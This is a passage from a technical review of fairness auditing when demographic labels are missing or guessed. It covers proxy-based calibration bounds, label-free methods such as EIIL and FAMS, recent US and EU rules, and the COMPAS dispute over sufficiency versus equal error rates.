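The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but kept the ban on asking applicants about their group membership. The amendment removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect, even without intent to discriminate (Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026). The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026. Four organisations are challenging it in court, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. While the rule stands, lenders have one less legal reason to compare groups, and so presumably less reason to guess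 who belongs to them.

The European Union has moved the other way. Its data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and religion, but Article 10(5) of the AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a on 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, and in tools outside the high-risk category, such as those that score applications for permits.

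Under Article 4a, the processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient. The organisation must control access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The European Commission had proposed the lower standard of "necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the Council and the Parliament raised it. Article 4a does not mention guessed labels.

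### How to guess a group

Bayesian improved surname geocoding, a common American method, estimates a person's race from census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The neighbourhood raises the odds that the applicant is Black from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. This assumes that, within each race, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. If an analyst labels every such applicant Black, one label in five will be wrong.

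Another approach is to train a classifier on a separate dataset that records both people's features and their groups. Bharti and colleagues did this with census records and chest X-rays, from which a neural network can predict a patient's race and sex.

### How wrong guesses distort the gap

Suppose 2,000 people all have a score of 0.5. Half are in group 1, where 60% have the outcome, and half are in group 2, where 40% do, so the two calibration curves are 0.20 apart at this score. A proxy mislabels one person in five, 200 from each group. The table shows how the measured distance between the curves depends on which people the proxy mislabels.

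| People mislabelled | Rate in guessed group 1 | Rate in guessed group 2 | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 200 from each group, at random | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| From group 1, 200 without the outcome; from group 2, 200 with it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| From group 1, 200 with the outcome; from group 2, 200 without it | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20, reversed |

Random errors mix the groups, so the guessed groups look more alike than the real ones. If the groups are equal in size and a share e of each is mislabelled at random, the measured distance is the true distance times 1 − 2e. Here e is 0.2, so the factor is 0.6, and an analyst who knew the error rate could divide the measured distance of 0.12 by 0.6 to recover the true distance of 0.20.

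Mislabelling shrinks the measured distance more when one group is small. If group 2 made up 10% of the 2,000 people and the proxy still mislabelled a random fifth of each group, fewer than a third of the people labelled group 2 would belong to it. The measured distance would then be only 0.06.

The last two rows show why dividing by 0.6 is risky. The error rate is the same, but the errors are related to the outcome. This could easily happen when group labels are guessed from surnames and addresses. The method is more likely to mislabel Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If these applicants repay more often than other Black applicants with the same score, the measured repayment rate for Black applicants will be too low.

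A proxy built from the model's own inputs can miss a gap completely. In the earlier example, people's features sort them into two types, with nine-tenths of each type from one group. If the type serves as the guessed group, only one label in ten is wrong, and the best score from the features is perfectly calibrated for both guessed groups. Yet its sufficiency gap for the real groups is 0.036. To find gaps caused by missing group information, a proxy needs information that isn't in the model's inputs.

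### A limit on the true error

Bharti and colleagues avoid assuming anything about which people the proxy mislabels. They measure a group's violation of multicalibration (calibration within every group in a collection) by its ECE times its share of the population. In the example, each group has an ECE of 0.10 and a share of one half, so its violation is 0.05. They prove that

true group's violation ≤ guessed group's violation + min(e, √(L × e)),

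where e is now the share of the whole population that the proxy wrongly places inside or outside the group, and L is the model's average squared loss.

People the proxy classifies correctly count equally towards both violations, so only the people it misclassifies contribute to the difference. A score and an outcome differ by at most 1, so those people can change the violation by at most e. If the model's loss is smaller than e, the square root gives a tighter limit.

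To compute this, the model's developer needs people's features and outcomes. Someone else, with data on features and true groups, builds the proxy and reports its error rate, so nobody needs a dataset with both groups and outcomes. Someone must still have true group labels, and the error rate must hold for the people the model scores. A lender that guesses groups from surnames may not know the error rate among its own applicants.

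If the proxy mislabels one person in five at random, the violation measured on the guessed groups is 0.03, so the true violation is at most 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23. Dividing by the group's share gives an upper bound of 0.46 on its ECE, which is actually 0.10. This bound is barely informative, because a score of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. If the proxy mislabelled only one person in fifty, the same calculation would give an upper bound of about 0.14 on each group's ECE.

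The limit is uninformative whenever the proxy's error rate is at least as high as the group's share of the population. A useless proxy that puts nobody in the group is wrong only about the group's members, so its error rate equals their share. A proxy with a higher error rate can't give a better limit.

### Correcting the model across guessed groups

Only two parts of the worst-case limit depend on the model: its loss and its violations for the guessed groups. Bharti and colleagues prove that correcting a model can't raise this limit if the corrected model's loss is no higher than the original's and its largest violation for any guessed group is below the original's smallest. To try to meet these conditions, they run a multicalibration algorithm on the guessed groups.

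When the proxy's errors are random, correcting the scores for the guessed groups also helps the real groups. In the example, the correction changes the scores to 0.56 for guessed group 1 and 0.44 for guessed group 2, and the real groups' ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.064. Mislabelled people do worse, because their scores are now 0.16 away from their real group's rate instead of 0.10.

But the theorem covers only the worst case, so the true error can rise while the limit falls. In the last row of the table, the correction gives guessed group 1 a score of 0.4 and guessed group 2 a score of 0.6. The limit falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but the real groups' ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.16.

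### The experiments

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on about 200,000 Californian census records from 2018 and on 127,118 chest X-rays. They withheld race, sex or both from the model and guessed them from the remaining features or the image. The table gives the limit on the largest violation in any group, before and after they corrected a decision tree.

| Task | Withheld | Limit before | Limit after |
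|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The researchers also had the true labels and used them to check that the real violations were below the limits. Sex was easy to guess in the insurance task partly because one feature recorded whether a person had given birth in the past year.

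Correction helped only the decision tree. On the census data, logistic regression and random forests were already well calibrated for both the real and the guessed groups. On the X-rays, a logistic regression and a network trained on the images had limits of 0.11 and 0.12 without correction, and correction made almost no difference. Hansen and colleagues likewise found that multicalibration mostly helps models with poorly calibrated scores.

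A limit on the largest violation can also guarantee little for small groups. A group's violation can't exceed its share of the population, so a limit of 0.13 guarantees nothing for groups smaller than 13%, although a particular group's own limit may be lower. In the income task, most of the remaining 0.13 probably comes from the proxy for white women, which was wrong for 12.2% of people, and correcting the model can't reduce that error. The proxy for Black women was wrong for only 2.7% of people, but a proxy that recognised no Black women would be wrong about as often, because they are only about 3% of California's population.

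### What an audit should report

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, proposes nine items to report when an organisation has real group labels for only some people. An audit should list the methods it compared, the rule for choosing between them, and any methods that gave identical predictions. It should also state how much the result changes when the audit is rerun with every label present, how many labels are missing, and whether some groups are missing more labels than others. Finally, it should report the gaps for combined groups such as Black women, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and how often a different group is the worst off.

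Tomar supports the list with an audit of five ways to train or adjust a model on four census tasks. Hiding between 20% and 100% of the labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present and a different random seed changed it more often, in 53.8%, but the reruns also drew different samples of people, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, but two of the methods had then become identical to ordinary training. Counting identical methods once lowers this to 43.7%.

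These results concern group labels missing from training. Tomar kept all the true labels for evaluation and for choosing the method, and measured differences in decisions and error rates, not calibration. None of the nine items covers guessed labels, so anyone who uses them to audit calibration should also report how they guessed the labels and the error rate of the guesses for each group, if possible separately for people with and without the outcome.

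### Objections to guessing race or sex

One objection to guessing is that it assigns a race or sex to people who may have chosen not to disclose it. Bharti and colleagues accept that guessed labels, or proxies, can compromise privacy and reinforce discrimination, but argue that models often learn these attributes indirectly anyway. They say organisations should use proxies only to assess and promote fairness, after consulting policymakers and others affected. European data protection authorities have called for strict limits even on using real sensitive data to detect bias, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026).

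Guessed group labels are easier to defend for measuring a gap between groups than for correcting it. An analyst measuring the gap can delete the guesses after computing the totals. A correction based on guessed labels has to be applied to every new person, so the organisation must keep guessing, and each person's guessed race then affects their score. For a US lender, that could count as discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

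Others object to the categories themselves. Wang and colleagues note that *Gender Shades*, a well-known study of facial analysis, recorded skin type instead of race because racial labels change over time and between places. In audits of systems that detect toxic comments, dialect may matter more than race. An audit can be more informative if it uses the trait that affects the model, but a legal audit may still need the legally protected categories.

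Guessed labels can also give false reassurance, as in the examples where the measured gap was too small or zero. The limit proved by Bharti and colleagues addresses this problem for large groups with accurate proxies. For small groups, it is better to ask people directly, which the self-test exception allows US lenders to do. But 3,000 answers would include only about 90 members of a group that makes up 3% of applicants, and people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't.

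## What can no label-free method guarantee?

A method that uses only inputs and outcomes can't guarantee matching calibration curves for groups that the inputs do not identify. Two populations can produce the same training data, but a score that is sufficient in one can be far from sufficient in the other. To guarantee a match, a developer has to assume something about the groups or obtain some group labels. With many methods described as label-free, developers still use group labels to choose the settings.

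### Two populations with the same data

Suppose a lender has records of 800 past applicants, who fall into two types based on their inputs. Of the 400 people of one type, 120 repaid, and of the 400 of the other, 280 did, so the natural scores are 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows two ways these people could divide into demographic groups.

| Score | Repaid, everyone | Population 1, group 1 | Population 1, group 2 | Population 2, group 1 | Population 2, group 2 |
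|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 120 of 400 | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| 0.7 | 280 of 400 | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 120 of 200 |

In population 1 the score is sufficient. In population 2, group 1's rate is 0.1 above the common rate at both scores and group 2's is 0.1 below it, so the sufficiency gap is 0.1. The lender's file has no group column, so it is identical for both populations. Any training method will therefore treat them alike, and no test on the file can show which one the lender has. Changing the score wouldn't close the gap in population 2 either, because both types contain the same mix of groups, so any score computed from the type leaves the groups' rates 0.2 apart.

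The gap could be much larger than 0.1. If group 1 were everyone who repaid and group 2 everyone who did not, their repayment rates would be 1 and 0 at both scores, and the gap would be 0.42. In general, if a fraction r of the people at some score have the outcome, the gap at that score can be anywhere from 0 to 2r(1 − r), and inputs and outcomes alone do not narrow that range.

The upper end of that range does limit the gap when predictions are nearly perfect. At a score where 1% of people have the outcome, the average gap is at most 0.02. Scores for default or disease are rarely that close to 0 or 1, though, and a small group can still have a larger gap than the average.

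The missing information that adds to the excess risk also limits what a method can guarantee. This limit doesn't apply to groups that the inputs determine. For example, a lender that records age can compare calibration curves across age groups using its own data.

### How far proxies narrow the range

Other data about the groups can help. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) consider an auditor with two datasets that share some proxies, such as surname and address. One has decisions and outcomes, and the other has people's groups. Kallus, Mao and Zhou prove that, without further assumptions, even unlimited amounts of such data do not determine the differences between groups unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the decisions and outcomes. Their result covers the difference in repayment rates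 among approved applicants, which is a test of sufficiency for a score with two values.

Suppose 1,000 applicants all score 0.5. Half live in an area where 90% of applicants are in group 1, and 300 of them repaid. The other half live in an area where 10% are in group 1, and 200 of them repaid. Without group labels, we can't tell how many of the 50 group 2 members in the first area repaid, or how many of the 50 group 1 members in the second. If all of the former and none of the latter repaid, both groups have a repayment rate of 0.5 and the calibration curves coincide at this score. If the reverse is true, the rates are 0.7 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2. If the areas were instead 99% and 1% group 1, with the same number of repayments in each, the gap between the curves would be between 0.18 and 0.22.

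An auditor can get a single figure by assuming that group is unrelated to repayment within each area. In the example with 90% and 10%, the distance is then 0.16. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic when there are only a few proxies, such as surname and address. They cite two studies of mortgage data in which using guessed race overstated the true disparity, whereas purely random errors in the guesses would have understated it. In their own tests, the range was wide for mortgage decisions with location and income as proxies, but narrow for doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race very well.

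### Data can't show which features are stable

EIIL and similar methods look for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every group, without any record of the groups. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and outcomes alone do not determine which features these are. In their example, a version of the coloured digits, shape matches the label for 75% of images and colour for 85%, independently of each other. Two different populations, each made up of two equal-sized groups, fit these figures. Lin and colleagues call the groups environments, but they could equally be demographic groups.

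| Population and group | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1, group 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Population 1, group 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Population 2, group 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Population 2, group 2 | 70% | 85% |

In population 1, a score based on shape alone is sufficient, and one based on colour alone has a sufficiency gap of 0.05. In population 2, the reverse is true. The pooled images are identical in both populations, so telling which case holds requires group labels. A score of 0.5 for every image would be sufficient in both populations, but it would be useless because it doesn't distinguish between images.

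The theorem extends this to any data pooled from several environments by showing that some other process, with different stable features, produces the same data. The proof swaps the roles of the features. One process draws a shape, then a label that depends on the shape, then a colour that depends on both. Another draws the colour first, then a label that depends on the colour, then a shape that depends on both. With the right probabilities at each step, the second process produces every combination of shape, label and colour as often as the first, so the images have the same distribution even though the label now depends on colour instead of shape.

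Lin and colleagues built both versions and tested models on images where the misleading feature matched the label only 10% of the time. One method they compared, Learning from Failure (LfF), trains a second model with more weight on cases that are hard for the first.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
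| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM with the environments supplied | 66.4% | 84.7% |

None of the three methods without environment labels did well on both. EIIL again succeeded only where the ordinary model had learned the wrong feature first.

### Extra information that suffices

Lin and colleagues' own method needs an extra variable recorded for every case, such as a time or a place. It uses only this variable to divide the data into environments, looks for the division across which the current model is least stable, and trains the model to be stable there. The variable must meet two conditions:

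- Given the stable features, it adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome.
- For every misleading feature, some division of the data by this variable changes how the feature relates to the outcome.

They prove that, under some further technical assumptions, the method finds the stable features when both conditions hold and can fail when either does not. EIIL violates the first condition because it can assign people to environments by their outcomes. A lender that used the applicant's neighbourhood would also violate it if the neighbourhood affects repayment in ways the stable features miss.

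A test of the method used celebrity photographs in which smiling was correlated with gender. The model never received gender, but it could use other recorded attributes, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one attribute, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. Accuracy was 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which was given gender, reached 75.0%.

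The first condition helps achieve sufficiency across a particular demographic split only if the extra variable determines the group, and such a variable is effectively a group label. The demographic split is then one of the possible divisions of the data, so a score fitted to the stable features has the same outcome rate in both groups at each score value.

Assumptions can also replace extra data. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove the same impossibility for graphs, such as molecular structures. They then assume that the misleading part of a graph varies across environments, and that the same part, stable or misleading, is the stronger signal in every environment. This does not seem to resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. In the table of two populations,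 colour is the stronger signal in every group, so both populations meet the assumption and still produce the same data.

### Someone has to choose the groups

An imperfect model is always miscalibrated on some group, such as everyone who repaid in the lender's example. Hansen and colleagues doubt that it is meaningful to ask for calibration on every such group, so they chose groups by features that practitioners might consider sensitive. In census data, these groups included seniors, multiracial people and Black women.

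Label-free methods also choose which groups to protect, though less openly. DRO protects groups above a certain size, ARL those that a simple model can recognise, and multicalibration those that a chosen family of functions picks out. EIIL protects the groups in whichever split most violates its invariance condition under a reference model. A developer who wants the calibration curves of men and women to match cannot be sure, without labels, that any of these choices covers that split.

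### Group labels in tuning

Wang and colleagues distinguish organisations that deliberately leave out demographic information from those that do not have it. An organisation that has the information can still tune and evaluate a model by group, but one without it can't reproduce the published results of most label-free methods, because the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes this point about EIIL and JTT, among others. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) acknowledges that its method also needs such data to perform at its best.

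In the experiments where JTT's worst-group accuracy fell so far without the labels, Liu and colleagues found that LfF's fell even more, from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. They also found that tuning for average accuracy typically leads to longer training and weaker limits on the size of the model's weights, and reweighting methods work badly under those conditions.

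A small labelled set may be enough, but it can be too small. JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 76.0% with a twentieth of the validation data, or about 60 photographs. On CelebA, which has a much larger validation set, a twentieth was still enough.

Some methods lose less performance without labels. *Just Mix Once* (2022) reports that its method, tuned by average accuracy on the bird dataset, came within about 5% of JTT tuned with labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that its method beat earlier ones when all were tuned by average performance, but that method still did worse than when it was tuned on the worst group.

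Another option is to tune on stand-in groups. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images and selects the model that performs best on its worst validation cluster. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) groups validation cases by their true class and the class predicted by a deliberately biased model. With two classes this makes four cells, and it selects the model with the highest average accuracy across them.

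Cells in which everyone has the same outcome can't be used to tune for sufficiency, because the observed rate is 0 or 1 at every score, whatever the model does. Clusters of inputs avoid this problem, but they help only to the extent that they match the real groups.

Tuning by average loss on held-out data is a reasonable way to pursue sufficiency without group labels, because by the excess-risk theorem a lower average loss means a smaller upper bound on the sufficiency gap. A developer who cares about worst-group accuracy doesn't have this advantage. Tuning this way can't reduce the part of the sufficiency gap that comes from missing group information.

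### What labels buy in training

*On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups* (Shui, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method to reduce the sufficiency gap when there are many groups and each has little data. The method starts from a bound much like the excess-risk theorem, which says that the sufficiency gap is at most four times the average distance between a person's score and the true outcome rate for people with the same features in the same group. A single model that is close to the best predictor for every group must therefore have a small gap.

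Their method, FAMS, keeps a mean and a spread for each weight of a neural network instead of a single value, and repeats two steps:

1. For each group in a random selection, train a copy of the shared model on that group's data, with a penalty for moving away from the shared model.
2. Move the shared model towards the copies.

The penalty prevents overfitting to noise in groups with few cases. Training uses group labels, but only the shared model makes predictions, so nobody has to know a new person's group.

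On two datasets, FAMS had a sufficiency gap about 0.03 smaller than the baselines, which included EIIL and GroupDRO. One dataset was Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict whether a review was positive and each of 200 users counted as a group. The other was toxic comments, with four groups defined by race. Accuracy fell slightly on the reviews and hardly changed on the comments. GroupDRO's larger gap is consistent with the Cluster-Focal comparison, where it did not calibrate well even with the true groups.

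The improvement is small compared with the gaps that remained, which were at least 0.2 for every method on the reviews. Much of each gap may be noise. The users had between 75 and 400 reviews each, and by the earlier rule of thumb, a user with 75 test reviews in ten bins would show a gap of about 0.11 even if the curves matched. The noise affects all the methods, so the differences between their gaps are more reliable than the sizes of the gaps. Shui and colleagues also plot the nine users with the largest gaps under ordinary training, and FAMS does much better for most of them. But these users' gaps were the largest partly by chance, so almost any other model would look better on them.

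When the penalty weight was close to zero, each group's copy overfitted its few reviews, and the shared model was less accurate and had a larger gap. When the weight was very large, the model learned almost nothing, and its accuracy was 55%. The gap was large then too, because users differ in how often they write positive reviews and a score that ignores the review doesn't account for this.

Shui and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the best predictors for the different groups are similar. In population 2 of the lender's example, the best predictors differ because the same type of applicant repays at different rates in the two groups. FAMS would give such applicants the same score in both groups and leave the gap at 0.1. Closing the gap would require knowing the applicant's group, or something that reveals it, at prediction time.

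### Learning the groups from the inputs

Some recent methods learn groups from the inputs and give each group its own model. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, train a network that sorts people into groups, together with a separate classifier for each group. They want each group's classifier to be more accurate for that group than a single classifier for everyone or another group's classifier, but their goal does not include calibration.

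When the method doesn't know the true groups, its best possible result, measured by how much each group gains from its own classifier, provably falls short of the best result with the true groups by at most three times the largest distance between a learned group and the matching true one. This distance is the largest difference, over pairs of classifiers, between how often the two disagree in the learned group and how often they disagree in the true group. If the inputs determine the true groups and the method finds them, the distance is zero and the method loses nothing.

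In practice the limit is loose. A distance of 0.02 allows a shortfall of 0.06, or six percentage points, while on Adult the method was only two points more accurate than a single classifier (83.4% against 81.3%). Splitting Adult by race and fitting a classifier to each part gave 80.7% accuracy, worse than not splitting. On a credit dataset of 1,000 people, accuracy was 74.2% with the learned groups, 70.7% with a single classifier and 65.9% with a split by sex.

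These results don't show that learned groups are better than real ones for fairness. The classifiers were logistic regressions, and the network that assigned people to them made the system more flexible than either alternative, which could explain the higher accuracy. Cai and colleagues also chose the settings that did best on the fairness measure they report and mention no separate validation data, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

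The theorem has the same weakness as the other guarantees for label-free methods. The training objective doesn't push the learned groups towards race or sex, and a developer can't calculate how far these are from the true groups without a sample of people whose groups are known.

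## Do matching curves make a model fair?

Matching calibration curves rule out one kind of unfairness, in which the same score stands for different risks in different groups, but not others. A sufficient score can still wrongly flag people far more often in one group than in another, predict the wrong outcome, or leave out evidence that would help one group. Decisions based on such a score can fail to be sufficient themselves.

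### The case for sufficiency

People who use a sufficient score don't have to read it differently for different groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that specialists in educational testing call a test with this property free of predictive bias. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, cite a philosophical argument by Loi and Heitz that a score miscalibrated for one group may amount to discrimination against that group.

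Sufficiency is also compatible with accuracy, since the best possible score based on people's features and groups satisfies sufficiency. Benger and Ligett contrast this with equal rates of favourable decisions and equal error rates, which generally require sacrificing accuracy.

Because ordinary training tends towards sufficiency anyway, Liu and colleagues consider sufficiency an adequate standard of fairness only where one would expect ordinary training, given enough data, to be fair.

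### The COMPAS dispute

The 2016 dispute over COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10, was about whether fairness means sufficiency or equal error rates. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to court and jail records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated scores of 5 or more as higher risk. The table is based on its counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

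| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled higher risk, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to be labelled low risk.

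Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, emphasised the fourth row, where the groups differ little. In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later brand, equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. In their rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores and colleagues also argued that ProPublica had failed to show bias. According to Chouldechova, they found that the same score went with the same rate of reoffending in both races. Chouldechova's own plots show approximately the same result.

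The score probably also failed sufficiency for sex, though this received less attention. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women labelled high risk (a score of 8 or more) reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same label. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are tied together by arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, called its base rate. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Then

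FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is then 0.6, its false negative rate (FNR) is 0.4, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.4 × p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate of reoffending. If the base rates are 51% and 39%, the score wrongly flags 42% of non-reoffenders in the first group and 26% in the second. When two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their FPRs or FNRs must differ unless the predictions are perfect.

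Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low and suggested 7. Chouldechova found that the error rates were still clearly unequal there.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, a score calibrated by group can have the same average in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

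A short calculation shows why. In a group with base rate q, let m₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and m₀ the average score of the others. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₀ = q, so q/(1 − q) = m₀/(1 − m₁).

If m₀ and m₁ are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so q must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0.

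### How large the difference must be

These theorems say that a difference must exist but not how big it is. Liu and colleagues give a minimum, using a measure they call the separation gap. For each person, it compares the average score of everyone with the same outcome with the average score of those in the person's own group with the same outcome. The gap is the average distance between the two. For the calibrated Bayes score, the best score from features and group, they prove that

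separation gap ≥ noise ratio × average distance between a group's base rate and the overall rate.

The noise ratio is the share of the outcome's variance that a person's features and group do not explain. It is 0 if they allow perfect prediction and 1 if they do not help predict the outcome.

Suppose two groups of 600 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The overall rate is 0.4, so the average distance from it is 0.1. Everyone's true rate is either 0.8 or 0.2, and their score equals that rate. In group 1, 300 people score 0.8 and 300 score 0.2. In group 2, 100 score 0.8 and 500 score 0.2. The outcome's variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the variance left when the true rate is known is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The noise ratio is 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67, so the separation gap must be at least 0.67 × 0.1 ≈ 0.067.

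| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of people with the outcome | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Average score of people without it | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The actual gap here is also 0.067, so the bound can't be improved in general. Even a gap that looks this small has sizable consequences for decisions. With a cutoff of 0.5, the score misses 20% of the people with the outcome in group 1 and 56% in group 2. It wrongly flags 20% of the people without the outcome in group 1 and 5% in group 2. Yet in both groups, 80% of the people it flags have the outcome, as do 20% of those it does not flag.

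For any other score, the guaranteed minimum is lower by 2 × √(excess risk / κ), the same kind of term that limits the calibration gap. With squared loss and an excess risk of 0.0001, the minimum falls from 0.067 to 0.047. In experiments by Liu and colleagues on the Adult dataset, the sufficiency gap shrank with more training data, but the separation gap did not.

Equalising the error rates in this example would add many false positives. To miss only 20% of cases in group 2, a decision-maker would have to flag 320 of the 500 people who score 0.2, and 256 of those 320 would not have the outcome.

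Whether unequal error rates are unfair depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova considers a sentencing policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum times the difference in FPR. If the penalties were 12 months and 3 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would get an average of 1.9 months more than their white counterparts, based on ProPublica's figures. If being flagged brings extra support instead, a false positive is less harmful and a missed case may matter more. Chouldechova points to the PCRA, a score used in the federal courts that is meant to guide efforts to reduce risk.

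Sufficiency can't settle this choice. Its defenders can argue that each person in the example received the right score, and that the error rates differ because the groups contain different numbers of high-risk people. But this doesn't help someone who was jailed and would not have reoffended.

### Reading differences between groups

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl and colleagues argue that differences in accuracy or error rates between groups are an unreliable sign of unfairness when the data are representative but reflect real disparities. Auditors often treat any such difference as evidence of unfairness, but even the best possible model is not guaranteed to perform equally across groups under any of the patterns of group difference the paper examines.

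They propose checking whether something specific accounts for a difference. The auditor reweights the whole population so that its mix of some variable matches the group's, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. Which variable to match depends on how the groups differ:

- If only the distribution of features differs, matching the features explains the difference in performance, provided that the model doesn't use the group as an input.
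- If only the frequency of the outcome differs, and sick people look alike in both groups, as do healthy people, matching the outcome explains it, again for a model without the group as an input.
- If the model is the best possible for every group, matching the scores explains it, whatever the pattern.

The earlier lender illustrates the third check. Its approved applicants repaid 63% of the time in group 1 and 87% in group 2. If the auditor reweights all approved applicants to have group 1's mix of scores, their repayment rate is 63%, the same as group 1's. The scores therefore account for the whole difference between the groups, and matching on them is a test of sufficiency.

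On the census data, matching people's features explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that a bad model can pass these checks. When only the features differ between groups, a very poor model that doesn't use the group passes the first check as easily as the best one. A poorly fitted model with severe fairness problems can also satisfy sufficiency. They recommend using the checks alongside the usual comparisons and stating the assumptions about how the data arose.

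### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Sufficiency is defined relative to the outcome recorded in the data, which may be badly chosen. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that was meant to find patients who needed extra care but predicted what their care would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at the same score Black patients were sicker. A score can therefore be close to sufficient for cost but far from sufficient for illness.

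Even when the outcome is the right one to predict, it can be recorded with errors. Suppose a score is sufficient for recorded diagnoses of heart disease, and at one value of the score 30% of men and 30% of women have a diagnosis. If doctors miss the disease in 10% of the men who have it and 40% of the women who have it, the true rates are 0.30/0.9 = 0.33 for men and 0.30/0.6 = 0.50 for women. The curves for recorded diagnoses match, but the curves for actual disease are 0.17 apart at that value.

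Zhang and colleagues analyse the general problem, assuming that, once a person's true outcome and group are known, the chance of a recording error doesn't depend on the person's features. Under this assumption, a score that is sufficient for the recorded outcomes is also sufficient for the true ones if the error rates are the same across groups, but generally isn't if they differ. If doctors missed 40% of cases in both sexes, the true rate in the example would be 0.50 for both, and the curves would still match.

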